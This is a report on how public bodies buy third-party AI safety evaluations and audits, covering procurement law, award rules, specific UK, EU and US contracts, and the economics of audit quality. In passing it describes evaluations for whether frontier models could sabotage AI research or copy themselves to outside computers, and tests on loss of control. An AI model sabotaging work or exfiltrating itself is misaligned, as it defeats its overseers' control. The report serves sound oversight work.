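# Buying third-party AI safety evaluations and audits: public procurement and the assurance it delivers

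## What public bodies buy and how the contracts are awarded

A third-party AI evaluation is a test of an AI model or system by an organisation other than its developer. It examines what the system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. For example, it might test whether a chatbot will help a novice culture a pathogen, or how far a software agent gets into a practice computer network. An AI audit is a broader independent check of a system, or of the company or agency behind it, against stated claims, rules or standards. Buyers of either are paying for assurance, which is the justified confidence that someone who did not do the testing can place in the result.

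Governments buy some AI safety evaluations and audits from outside because the skills are scarce and because developers have a stake in the results. They buy them under procurement law, the same rules that cover road repairs and office furniture. These rules let a public buyer (the government body that awards and pays for the contract) choose the cheapest adequate bidder, weigh price against quality, or, in some cases, award the contract without competition. The quality of a test report is harder to check than the quality of furniture, because a careful evaluator and a careless one can both report that they found nothing.

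### Three ways of paying for a test

In an oversight purchase, a public body pays for tests of private companies' models so that it can supervise those companies. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, would do this if it hired outside experts to test a company's model. Such a buyer has no product of its own to defend, but it needs either legal authority or the developer's cooperation to get access to the model.

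An agency that buys an evaluation for its own use pays for tests of a system that it runs or is about to run, such as software that flags suspicious benefit claims. The agency is then both the buyer and the auditee (the party whose system the auditor examines), and it may not welcome bad news about a new system it has already announced. Some governments require their agencies to check such systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, under which federal institutions must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation before they put an automated decision system into production. They must also test for unintended bias.

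Under an auditee-pays arrangement, the law requires a company to undergo an audit, and the company chooses and pays the auditor. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires firms that use automated tools in hiring to get a bias audit from an independent auditor before first use and every year after that. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a similar yearly duty on very large online platforms and search engines, with fines of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Public bodies do not pay for these audits and procurement law does not apply, but the state created the market for them and the public relies on them.

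An oversight body that accepts a low bid may get a less thorough search than it wanted, but an auditee that picks a cheap auditor may have wanted a limited search. Evidence about one arrangement should therefore be applied to the others with care.

### Who the auditors are

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. They sorted auditors into four types, mainly by who appoints them.

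| Auditor | Pressure on its judgement | Resources | Competence | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Public scrutiny | Inflexible | Grows if the subject is politically salient | Clearances and legal mandates |
| Publicly appointed auditor | Good work helps it win reappointment | Inflexible, because of tendering | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
| Auditee-selected auditor | Leniency helps it win reappointment | Flexible supply of firms | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
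| Internal auditor | The company's private interests | Directly available | Knows the product | Full internal access |

These are idealised traits from the auditing literature, and Stein and colleagues did not measure how well any of the regimes works. They also warn that publicly appointed auditors are only potentially independent, because many also sell consulting. The entry for those auditors also assumes that good work helps them win reappointment, which is true only if the buyer can recognise good work and the award rule gives credit for it. A buyer that always takes the cheapest adequate bid removes much of the incentive to do good work.

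Across the nine regimes, public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risks were uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive. Aviation is the clearest example. Radio-frequency devices are the opposite case, with private firms collecting and judging the evidence and the public body only supervising the firms. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, where the evaluator sees some or all of the model's internals. They would leave governance audits, security audits and many black-box tests (inputs and outputs only) to a private market under public supervision. They roughly estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public staff for this.

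Every audit has three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence, and judging that evidence. A government can buy any one of these and do the rest itself. For instance, it can commission a set of test questions from a university and have its own staff run them.

Writers define "third-party" differently. Cen and Alur reserve the term for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, and call a hired outsider an "external" auditor. Policy documents usually use the terms more loosely, so it helps to check who signed the contract. Auditors' independence is under debate in the United States, where a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary, classified government assessment of the cyber capabilities of frontier models (the most capable ones). Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security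 Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres do not depend on developers' fees, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, and they already hold government contracts. The proposal would give the US government publicly appointed auditors without a new price competition, but it would add a step before a decision.

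### What a clean report is worth

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. The definition splits into two factors:

audit quality = (chance of finding a problem that is there) × (chance of reporting it once found)

The first factor, the probability of detecting a problem, depends on the evaluator's skill, time, tools and access. In AI testing it also depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, added tools, repeated attempts or further training. The second factor, the probability of reporting what was found, depends mostly on independence. An evaluator who finds a hazard but softens the wording to keep a client has failed just as much as one who never looked. The definition fits AI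 less well than accounting, because accountants have detailed standards for what counts as a breach, while AI evaluators often have to argue about whether a finding is serious.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what is at stake. Take 100 AI systems and suppose that 20 of them hide a serious hazard. An evaluator with a detection probability of 30%, who reports everything it finds and never raises a false alarm, catches 6 of the hazards and misses 14. It issues clean reports on the 80 sound systems and on those 14, so 14 of its 94 clean reports are wrong, or about 15%. An evaluator with a detection probability of 80% misses only 4, and 4 of its 84 clean reports are wrong, about 5%. The reader of the weaker report started with a 20% worry and still has a 15% worry. In general, with a prior chance *p* of a hazard and audit quality *q*,

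P(hazard | clean report) = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)]

Reporting hazards matters as much as finding them. If the stronger evaluator reports only half of what it finds, its audit quality drops from 80% to 40%, and the chance of a hazard after a clean report is 13%, close to the figure for the weak evaluator. Reducing that chance to 1% requires audit quality of about 96%.

The 20% is an illustration, not an estimate, and assuming no false alarms is optimistic. If the stronger evaluator also wrongly flagged one sound system in ten, its clean reports would be almost as reliable, since a system that passed would still have only about a 5% chance of being unsound. But a third of its warnings would be mistaken, and a public body that acted on them would sometimes block a harmless product.

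A buyer can't tell from one clean report how good the evaluator is. Even across all hundred, the buyer sees only 94 clean reports from one evaluator and 84 from the other, and clients of the weaker evaluator, which gave the 94, may well be happier. To estimate the detection probability, a buyer needs evidence beyond the verdicts, for example from planting known flaws, repeating part of the work, or reading the method closely.

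### Award rules and payment forms

Under a lowest-price award, the contract goes to the cheapest bid that meets the minimum requirements. The term in US rules is "lowest price technically acceptable". The buyer marks each bid as pass or fail on technical grounds, so a bidder who offers twice the required testing gets no credit for the extra testing. Under a best price-quality ratio, the buyer scores both price and quality and picks the highest total, so a more expensive bid can win if its plan or team is good enough.

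In a direct award, the buyer gives the contract to one supplier without competition, typically because only one firm can do the job or because an emergency leaves no time. A call-off is a purchase under a framework, an agreement that sets terms in advance with a list of suppliers. Some frameworks let the buyer choose a listed firm directly, while others require a short competition among the listed firms. A call-off may use a quality weighting that was chosen years earlier for digital services in general.

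There is a reasonable case for awarding contracts on lowest price if the specification covers everything that matters. Competition on price then saves money without reducing quality, and it leaves officials less room to favour a friend. A buyer can specify the number of testing days, the access level and the team's qualifications. It is harder to specify the curiosity that leads an evaluator to follow up an odd result or keep rewriting a prompt. The case for lowest price therefore depends mainly on how much of an AI evaluation's value comes from that kind of work.

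The form of payment also affects how much effort the evaluator makes. Under a fixed price, the buyer knows the bill in advance, but the evaluator keeps whatever it does not spend, so each extra day of testing reduces its profit. Under time and materials, the buyer pays for days worked and for costs such as computing. The evaluator then has no reason to stop early and some reason to prolong the work, so the buyer needs staff who can tell useful hours from padding. The effect of payment by result depends on what counts as the result. A fee on delivery of the report encourages the evaluator to finish. Paying for each confirmed flaw, as software companies do in bug bounties, gives it a reason to keep looking, but it earns nothing for a long and honest search that finds no flaws, even though a regulator may need exactly that kind of search.

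The effect of a lowest-price award depends on how the firm is paid. A fixed fee pushes the firm to cut hours both when it bids and when it does the work. Daily rates are more likely to push it to use less senior staff.

### Procurement law in the EU, the UK and the US

In the EU, Directive 2014/24/EU requires public authorities to choose the "most economically advantageous tender", but they may identify it on price or cost alone unless national law forbids this. Clifford Chance's *EU public procurement reform* (2026) confirms that authorities may use price-only criteria without any explanation. According to the European Commission's *Public procurement* page, 55% of procedures use lowest price as the only criterion. That figure covers every kind of purchase, so it doesn't show how authorities buy AI tests in particular.

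On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation that would replace the three existing directives but is not yet law. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, the best price-quality ratio would become the standard award method, with a minimum weight for quality of 30%, or 50% in labour-intensive contracts. Buyers could still award contracts on price alone where specifications or performance conditions can sufficiently ensure quality. The 50% minimum is one of the Commission's measures on working conditions, so it may not apply to expert testing.

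The proposal still has to pass the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council. National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* reports that the institutions have set a political target of concluding negotiations by the end of 2027. The Commission's own internal review panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, objected to the quality floor in April 2026 and dropped its objection in June only with reservations. Commenting on a leaked draft, Clifford Chance expected the floor to mainly affect smaller purchases, since large ones are usually scored on quality already. One round of tests on one model could easily be a small purchase by government standards.

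The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, replaced the EU's "most economically advantageous tender" with the "most advantageous tender", the one that best satisfies the buyer's published award criteria. Dropping "economically" signalled that price need not dominate, but the Act sets no minimum weight for quality, so a buyer can still write criteria that let price decide. The Act also allows direct awards on listed grounds, including the absence of any alternative supplier, extreme urgency, and the purchase of novel services for research or development. The buyer normally has to publish a notice first.

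The EU directive and the UK Act both exempt many research and development contracts from the ordinary procedures, and under the Commission's reform a separate European Innovation Act would govern contracts purely for research services. Much AI evaluation involves inventing the test as well as running it, so it may count as research. A public body that can fairly describe the work that way has more freedom to choose on merit, and fewer outsiders will see how it chose.

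US law goes furthest in discouraging price-only awards for this kind of service. Section 880 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 requires civilian agencies to avoid lowest-price awards "to the maximum extent practicable" when a purchase is mainly for certain services, including cybersecurity, advanced electronic testing, audit or audit readiness, and other knowledge-based professional services. A 2021 final rule added these limits to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. The Defense Department has a parallel limit in *Subpart 215.1* of its FAR supplement, which lists electronic testing and knowledge-based services but not audits. An AI evaluation should count as a knowledge-based service even if an official doubts that it is "electronic testing". The wording discourages lowest-price awards but does not ban them, so an agency with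 a documented reason can still buy on price.

In 2025 the Trump administration began to rewrite the FAR under an order that, according to the law firm Wiley's *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*, limits the regulation to provisions that are required by statute or essential to sound procurement. The rewritten Part 15, on the government's *FAR Overhaul* site, keeps the lowest-price approach as section 15.103-2, which Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 15 crosswalk* shows is the old section 15.101-2 renumbered. Part 15 also includes a "tradeoff" approach, which weighs price against other factors, and an approach that gives the contract to the highest technically rated bidder with a fair and reasonable price. The limits for audit and testing services come from section 880, which only Congress can repeal, so they apply however the new section is worded. Because statute requires these limits, they also meet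 the order's test for staying in the regulation. Agencies have been adopting the rewritten parts through formal deviations from the old text, and Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes the move to proposed permanent rules in 2026.

### Laws that create demand

The EU has gone furthest in writing outside testing of general-purpose AI models into law. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act when the documents the office requested are not enough. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations, and it can fine a provider that refuses access. The Commission is not required to use these powers,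 so demand for outside testers depends on how often it does.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 2026, gives the European Commission strong terms of access. The Commission can ask for model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), source code, and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may also have to switch off logging so that it cannot watch the test. The Commission can find experts through an open call for expressions of interest, a standing list drawn up from such a call, direct appointment from the AI Act's scientific panel, or a procurement procedure under the Financial Regulation, which governs the EU institutions' own spending. Price has no stated role in the first three routes. They resemble call-offs and direct awards more than competitive bidding, and the experts' quality will depend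 on the selection criteria in the call.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the Act's obligations, creates demand for evaluations among developers. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories ensure that qualified independent external evaluators test their models that carry systemic risk, in addition to the companies' own tests. The evaluators should have adequate access, information, computing and staff, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. The developer appoints the evaluator and no public buyer takes part, so this is usually an auditee-pays arrangement. The market is also narrow. In a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under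 the systemic-risk duties.

The Code exempts developers from outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exemption sets no condition on the fee, so a company could in principle offer too little, attract nobody suitable and proceed. A developer may also rely on an evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff, so the Code doesn't require the developer to check whether a firm that won the work with a low bid has staffed it thinly.

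Both sets of rules rely on the same small pool of specialists and create conflicting incentives for them. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An evaluator paid an ordinary fee probably qualifies, but it is less clear that a firm earning most of its income from one laboratory does. When the Commission appoints experts under Article 92, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator who gains experience by working for developers may therefore look less independent to the Commission, while one who turns developers down currently has very few other customers.

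## What published contract notices show about AI evaluation purchases

Public buyers in the UK, the EU and the US generally have to publish a notice when they invite bids for a sizeable contract or award one. Public records from January 2024 to January 2026 show at least ten purchases of AI evaluations, or of the tools and methods that evaluators need. The records list price as the sole award criterion for just one of the ten, and in that case the buyer had already decided that no other supplier could do the work. This gives little support to the idea that AI testing goes to the cheapest bidder, but it doesn't refute it, because the records omit the award criteria for six of the ten purchases.

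### The UK's purchases

Most of the notices come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which buys for the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a directorate of DSIT that tests frontier models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

In January 2024 DSIT (2024) agreed to pay FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, £235,084 for "tool-enabled bio evals", which test what a model can do in biology when it has software tools. DSIT made a direct award on the ground that, for technical reasons, only FutureHouse could supply the service. The notice lists price as the only award criterion, but with one bidder DSIT could only negotiate the price or decline to buy.

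In August 2024 the department used an open procedure, in which any supplier may bid, for a 12-month project worth an estimated £950,000. According to DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), the supplier would help to calibrate automated graders (software that marks a model's answers), run compliance evaluations, and support human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Calibration matters because a grader that marks correct answers as wrong makes a dangerous model look harmless. Price was one of several criteria, which DSIT detailed only in the tender documents on its purchasing portal. Bidders had a month to respond.

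Two months later, DSIT hired Smarter Society, a small London company, for £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations (DSIT, 2025). AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number of evaluations in its suite. DSIT bought the service through a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that new firms can join at any time. The notice does not specify whether the listed firms competed for the contract. DSIT awarded it 12 days after the closing date, and it ran for just over five months.

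The fund's managers therefore chose which evaluators would write the tests, and the public notice does not cover that choice. The emphasis on numbers and the short deadline could also have favoured tests that were quick to finish, depending on how AISI and Smarter Society chose the projects.

The clearest evidence on price is a £5 million contract that DSIT gave in July 2025 to the UK arm of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) weights quality at 70, price at 20 and social value (wider benefits such as jobs and training) at 10. The contract drew 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. DSIT did not publish the losing prices, so Rethink Priorities may have been among the cheapest bidders as well as the best. The initial estimate was £2.5 million, half the final value, and the notice does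 not explain the difference.

In October 2025 AISI paid SaferAI, a Paris organisation that works on AI risk management, £63,542.92 to review AISI's own risk assessment methods (DSIT, 2025). This was another direct award on technical grounds. Because AISI was both the customer and the subject of the review, SaferAI had some reason to be gentle if it hoped for more work, but an institute that commissions a review of its own methods presumably wants some criticism.

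DSIT's later awards have even less to do with testing particular models. In December 2025 it chose RAND Europe, a policy research institute, for a six-month, £348,959 project to develop ways to spot and monitor risks as critical infrastructure operators adopt advanced AI (DSIT, 2026). The contract was another call-off from a dynamic purchasing system, awarded two weeks after the closing date.

DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) announces a later and much larger award, a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before tax for the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards. The centre will support the creation of new testing tools, study how to measure highly capable systems, and help companies develop assurance products. DSIT planned a direct award because it saw no competition for technical reasons and no reasonable alternative. This justification is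 less obvious for a new AI testing research centre than for maintaining measurement standards, because a university might also have hosted the centre, and the notice does not explain DSIT's reasoning. DSIT published the notice 12 days before the earliest signing date, which gave rivals a little time to object.

### The EU tender

The EU's AI Office has bought outside help with enforcing the AI Act through one tender in six lots, separate contracts on which organisations can bid individually. Under the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), five lots each cover one type of systemic risk. The sixth pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* gives the rounded total. The advertised budgets were:

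| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8m |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2m |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8m |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2m |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2m |
| 6 | Interface for testing agents | €1.08m |

Contractors on the five risk lots first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could occur and what level of model ability should cause concern. They then build new tests that stay private to the Commission, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. They also fit existing public tests into the same framework and write a standard procedure and report template. After that, they brief the office regularly on new models, methods and incidents. The office can order more complex work, including red-teaming (deliberate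 attempts to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies.

Much of this work concerns the method, the first of the three stages of an audit, as do several UK purchases and most of the US ones. Governments have largely been buying tests, and have kept the option of having their own staff run them and judge the results. A test is easier to inspect than a verdict, because the buyer's staff can read the questions, run them on several models and see whether the scores make sense. But a poor test does damage for longer, because if it misses a hazard, it will miss it in every model the office examines until somebody notices.

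The winners of two lots have described their teams. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI's staff announce that their non-profit research organisation leads Lot 1. Its partners are SaferAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds tests of models' biological knowledge. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and Equistamp for engineering the tests. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on Lot 4.

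A team led by the consultancy Technopolis Group won Lot 5, according to the firm's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It is working with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

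Neither announcement gives the contract price, the number of rival bids or the weight that the Commission gave to quality. Even so, the budgets appear to limit how much work the evaluators can do. If the Lot 1 team receives the full €1.8 million over its three years, its six organisations will share €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 each, which might pay for one experienced specialist at each. An uplift study needs participants, supervision and expert graders, so a few ambitious studies could use up much of the budget. Giving quality a high weight would help the Commission choose the best team, but it would not increase the budget.

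### US purchases and plans

The main buyer in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

In March 2025, NIST sought information about possible suppliers of AI tests it planned to buy. The tests would measure how well frontier models write software and carry out AI research, including whether they could sabotage such work or copy themselves to outside computers (NIST, 2025). Suppliers needed previous experience of assessing frontier models and technical staff with three to five years in AI. NIST did not count experience of merely using AI systems or assessing them for procurement. The call was market research, and NIST made no commitment to buy.

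Two months later it was inviting bids to develop tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. The contract described in NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) was open to any firm and had no existing contractor. NIST warned that it could cancel the purchase if it failed to get approvals under the Trump administration's cost-efficiency order. The purchase went ahead, and in August 2025 NIST named five winners in an award notice with the same title: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science.

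Each of the five holds a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for later orders but doesn't commit NIST to place any. The contract database Federal Compass explains in *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* that agencies use such agreements when they don't yet know how much they will need or at what price. NIST may weigh price quite differently when it places an order than when it chose the five firms. Federal Compass records a first order to SecureBio, worth $331,800, in October 2025. The award notice gives a total ceiling of $3 million, and Signature Science (2025) describes its own agreement in the same terms. It is unclear whether the five firms share that ceiling or have $3 million each, so the programme's maximum could be either $3 million or $15 million.

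NIST used an existing group of suppliers for cybersecurity tests. HigherGov (2025), another contract database, lists an order of up to $2,095,338 for Analygence to develop tasks that measure frontier models' cyber abilities. The order came under a broader agreement for cybersecurity and privacy support, and only small businesses could compete for it. NIST received two bids and pays Analygence by labour hours rather than a fixed price.

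In February 2026 CAISI also looked for companies to host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026) would require the host to make new models available within a few business days, keep no data from the tests, and use a checklist to confirm that each model was running correctly. A badly configured model may reason poorly or fail to use its tools, and an evaluator could mistake that for a lack of ability. NIST asked for prices in line with the rest of the industry, a looser condition than requiring the lowest price. It expected to award a contract by the end of June 2026.

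The defence and intelligence agencies want to buy a complete testing system. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes a joint call, MYSTIC DEPOT, for benchmarks and an evaluation harness, which is software that gives a model tasks and scores its answers. Agencies would use it to test any vendor's AI system for government work, including on classified networks and over simulated battlefield connections that keep failing. The call also covers automated red-teaming, benchmarks that resist gaming, and a way for experts to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

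The Pentagon gave companies 13 days to respond to MYSTIC DEPOT. It used a commercial solutions opening, a procedure in which an agency describes a problem, companies propose solutions, and the agency negotiates with the companies it finds most promising. This gives the agency wide discretion to judge quality, but it also makes the reasons for the final choice harder for outsiders to follow.

### How often price decided the award

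The table leaves out the three US plans because the agencies had not awarded contracts when they published them. A dash marks an item missing from the public record.

| Buyer | Task | Value | Procedure | Criteria and weights | Bids | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Biology tests | £235,084 | Direct award | Price only | 1 | FutureHouse |
| DSIT | Chemistry and biology evaluations | £950,000 (estimate) | Open procedure | Price and other criteria; weights not in notice | – | – |
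| DSIT | Fund for outside evaluations | £2.3m | Call-off | – | – | Smarter Society |
| DSIT | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | £5m | Call-off | Quality 70, price 20, social value 10 | 18 | Rethink Priorities |
| DSIT | Review of AISI's methods | £63,542.92 | Direct award | Quality 100, price 100 | 1 | SaferAI |
| DSIT | Risks in critical infrastructure | £348,959 | Call-off | – | – | RAND Europe |
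| DSIT | Centre for AI Measurement | £10.5m | Direct award | – | – | National Physical Laboratory |
| European Commission | Six lots on systemic risk | About €9m | Open procedure | – | – | Teams under FAR.AI (Lot 1) and Technopolis (Lot 5) |
| NIST | Chemistry and biology evaluations | $3m ceiling | Open competition for ordering agreements | – | – | Five firms |
| NIST | Cyber evaluation tasks | Up to $2.1m | Order limited to small businesses | – | 2 | Analygence |

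Three of the ten purchases were direct awards. In two more, DSIT weighed price against other criteria. For the other five, the public record doesn't show what the buyer weighed. No record shows several firms competing on price alone. Even if all five unknown cases were lowest-price awards, they would be only half the total. The two NIST purchases are unlikely to have been lowest-price awards, because under section 880 civilian agencies are supposed to avoid such awards for knowledge-based services. The EU and UK rules contain no comparable barrier, so it is harder to guess how the two UK call-offs and the EU tender were awarded.

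Ten purchases are a small sample, and seven of them come from one British department. The sample also leaves out agencies that test software for their own use, such as a council checking a benefits tool. Their purchases may be too small to require a notice, or may be part of a larger IT contract. These agencies have less expertise than AISI and are perhaps less willing to hear bad news, so they may well pay more attention to price.

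Direct awards, which are made without competition, account for about £10.8 million of the £19.4 million in the seven UK notices, or 56%. This lack of competition is more striking than any preference for low prices, but it comes almost entirely from the National Physical Laboratory's contract, which pays for measurement research more than for tests of particular models. Without that contract, direct awards make up about 3% of the remaining value. The Rethink Priorities contract makes up 56%, and it was awarded through a competition in which quality counted three and a half times as much as price.

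Counting award methods from the form fields alone gives wrong results. The SaferAI notice, titled "Justification", gives technical quality and price a weight of 100 each and lists a highest offer of £64,000, although only one firm bid. The FutureHouse notice has the contract value, "235084", as its title. DSIT marked that purchase as falling outside the procurement regulations but cited one of those regulations to justify it. The Rethink Priorities notice enters the price weight twice, so its weights add up to 120. It also lists the purchase as an award without a prior call for competition, probably because the form had no good option for a call-off. A database built from these fields would misleadingly record FutureHouse as a lowest-price award and Rethink Priorities as an uncompetitive one.

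Commercial summaries of contracts can be misleading. NIST opened the competition for SecureBio's agreement to everyone, but Federal Compass describes the agreement as "not competed under any preference program", which a reader could take to mean that there was no competition. The phrase refers to preferences such as those for small businesses. Notices can also appear late. DSIT published the notice for the £2.3 million evaluation fund in October 2025, almost a year after the award and six months after the contract ended. Some purchases from 2026 may therefore still be missing from the public record.

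A notice is also a poor guide to the quality of the work. DSIT's notices do not report how many days the evaluators spent, how much access they had to the models, how hard they tried to draw out a model's abilities, or whether they found anything. A 70% weight for quality rewards a convincing proposal, but the firm that wrote it may still do mediocre work, and the cheapest bidder may do excellent work. To learn which award method leads to better evidence, a researcher would have to match the contracts with the tests the suppliers delivered and check how many known hazards those tests detect.

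### A small pool of suppliers

The winners, partners and subcontractors in these ten purchases include 21 named organisations, not counting the two universities on Lot 5. Only FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI appear more than once, and they are the three partners in the EU's CBRN lot. FAR.AI also has a role on Lot 4, SaferAI reviewed AISI's methods, and SecureBio develops tests for the US. SecureBio (2026) calls the EU work its second major government contract for biological evaluations. The overlap is therefore concentrated in the assessment of catastrophic misuse, where expertise in both AI and weapons is rare.

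The number of bidders also depends on how the buyer runs the competition. The UK's cyber and autonomy contract drew 18 bids, while NIST's order for cyber tasks drew two. For the UK contract, DSIT bought from a list that suppliers could join at any time. NIST limited its order to small businesses that were already on an agreement for general cybersecurity support, which probably excluded most organisations that specialise in frontier models. The UK contract was also worth more. Receiving two bids therefore doesn't mean that only two organisations could do the work.

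More vendors offer ordinary AI testing than frontier AI safety evaluations. In 2022 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) announced purchasing agreements with 79 vendors for AI test and evaluation. Much of what those vendors offer, such as checking that an image classifier works in bad weather, does not prepare them to test whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen. Still, firms with experience in test design, secure computing and government contracts could enter the frontier market if they hired specialists in the relevant risks.

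Large firms may already have too much of an advantage. In 2025, an adviser who helps organisations bid for EU contracts complained on an online forum that AI tenders worth millions kept going to the same standard consultancies, which won by default because they knew the paperwork. The adviser gave no figures and had an interest in persuading specialists to bid. Later awards only partly fit the complaint. Technopolis leads Lot 5, though it brought in Algorithm Audit, which specialises in the subject, and Deloitte is one of NIST's five suppliers. But a specialist non-profit leads Lot 1, and Rethink Priorities won the largest competitive contract in the UK.

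A weaker version of the complaint is more plausible. The adviser's rule of thumb is that an organisation with fewer than 15 people needs a partner to bid for the EU work, and several small specialists did join as partners or subcontractors. Experience with public contracts seems to help an organisation lead a bid, while smaller groups supply part of the expertise. This can work well if the specialists control the technical decisions. If the lead firm keeps most of the budget and uses the specialists' names mainly to strengthen the proposal, the buyer gets less expertise than it gave the bid credit for. NIST's requirement for experience with frontier models is one way to stop a generalist from winning on paperwork alone, but it also makes it harder for newcomers to compete.

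Another drawback of relying on the same few specialists is that their mistakes can affect evaluations in more than one country. SecureBio will bring its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework. It will also measure how human experts perform so the office can tell whether a model's score is alarming. Sharing tests saves money and makes results easier to compare between governments. But if the EU and the US both relied on one supplier's tests, two reports that found no problems with a model would be much weaker evidence of its safety than they seemed.

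In the earlier example, 20 of 100 systems were hazardous. Suppose two evaluators each find 80% of those hazards and report everything they find. If their misses are independent, a system with two clean reports has about a 1% chance of being hazardous. If they use the same test and miss the same hazards, the chance is about 5%, the same as after one clean report.

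## Economic theory: why low prices can select weak assurance

Contract notices can't show whether a cheap evaluation is a worse one, but economists' models of other trades show when price competition favours the weaker supplier. Most of these models were developed for weapons, buildings or car repairs, so applying them to AI requires judging which assumptions still hold.

### A service that the buyer cannot judge

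Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of "search goods", which buyers can inspect before they pay, and wine as an example of "experience goods", which they can judge only by using them. With a credence good, the seller is an expert who knows better than the customer what the customer needs, and the customer may stay in doubt even after using it. In car repair, a standard example, a driver whose car runs again can't easily tell whether it needed the new part, although inspecting the old part may help (Dulleck and Kerschbamer 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).

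Like any seller of a credence good, an AI evaluator could do too little testing, add tests that nobody needs, or bill for work it never did. Shallow testing is the most dangerous of these and the hardest to spot. A badly repaired car soon breaks down, but a missed hazard in a model may not be triggered for years. Even after an accident, the buyer can't be sure that the evaluator was careless, because a careful evaluator with an 80% chance of detecting each hazard still misses one in five.

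An evaluation that finds a problem is easier to judge, because the buyer's staff can repeat the steps and see the model misbehave. The difficulty is mainly with clean reports, which made up 84 to 94 of every 100 in the earlier example. Buyers with their own testers, such as AISI, also have less difficulty.

### Leniency and low effort

The two factors in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, finding a problem and reporting it, tend to fail for different reasons. Leniency, a failure to report, is mainly a danger when the auditee pays and wants a pass. Low effort, a failure to look properly, is mainly a danger when a public buyer pays and can't see the work, because the evaluator doesn't mind reporting problems but has to spend money to find them.

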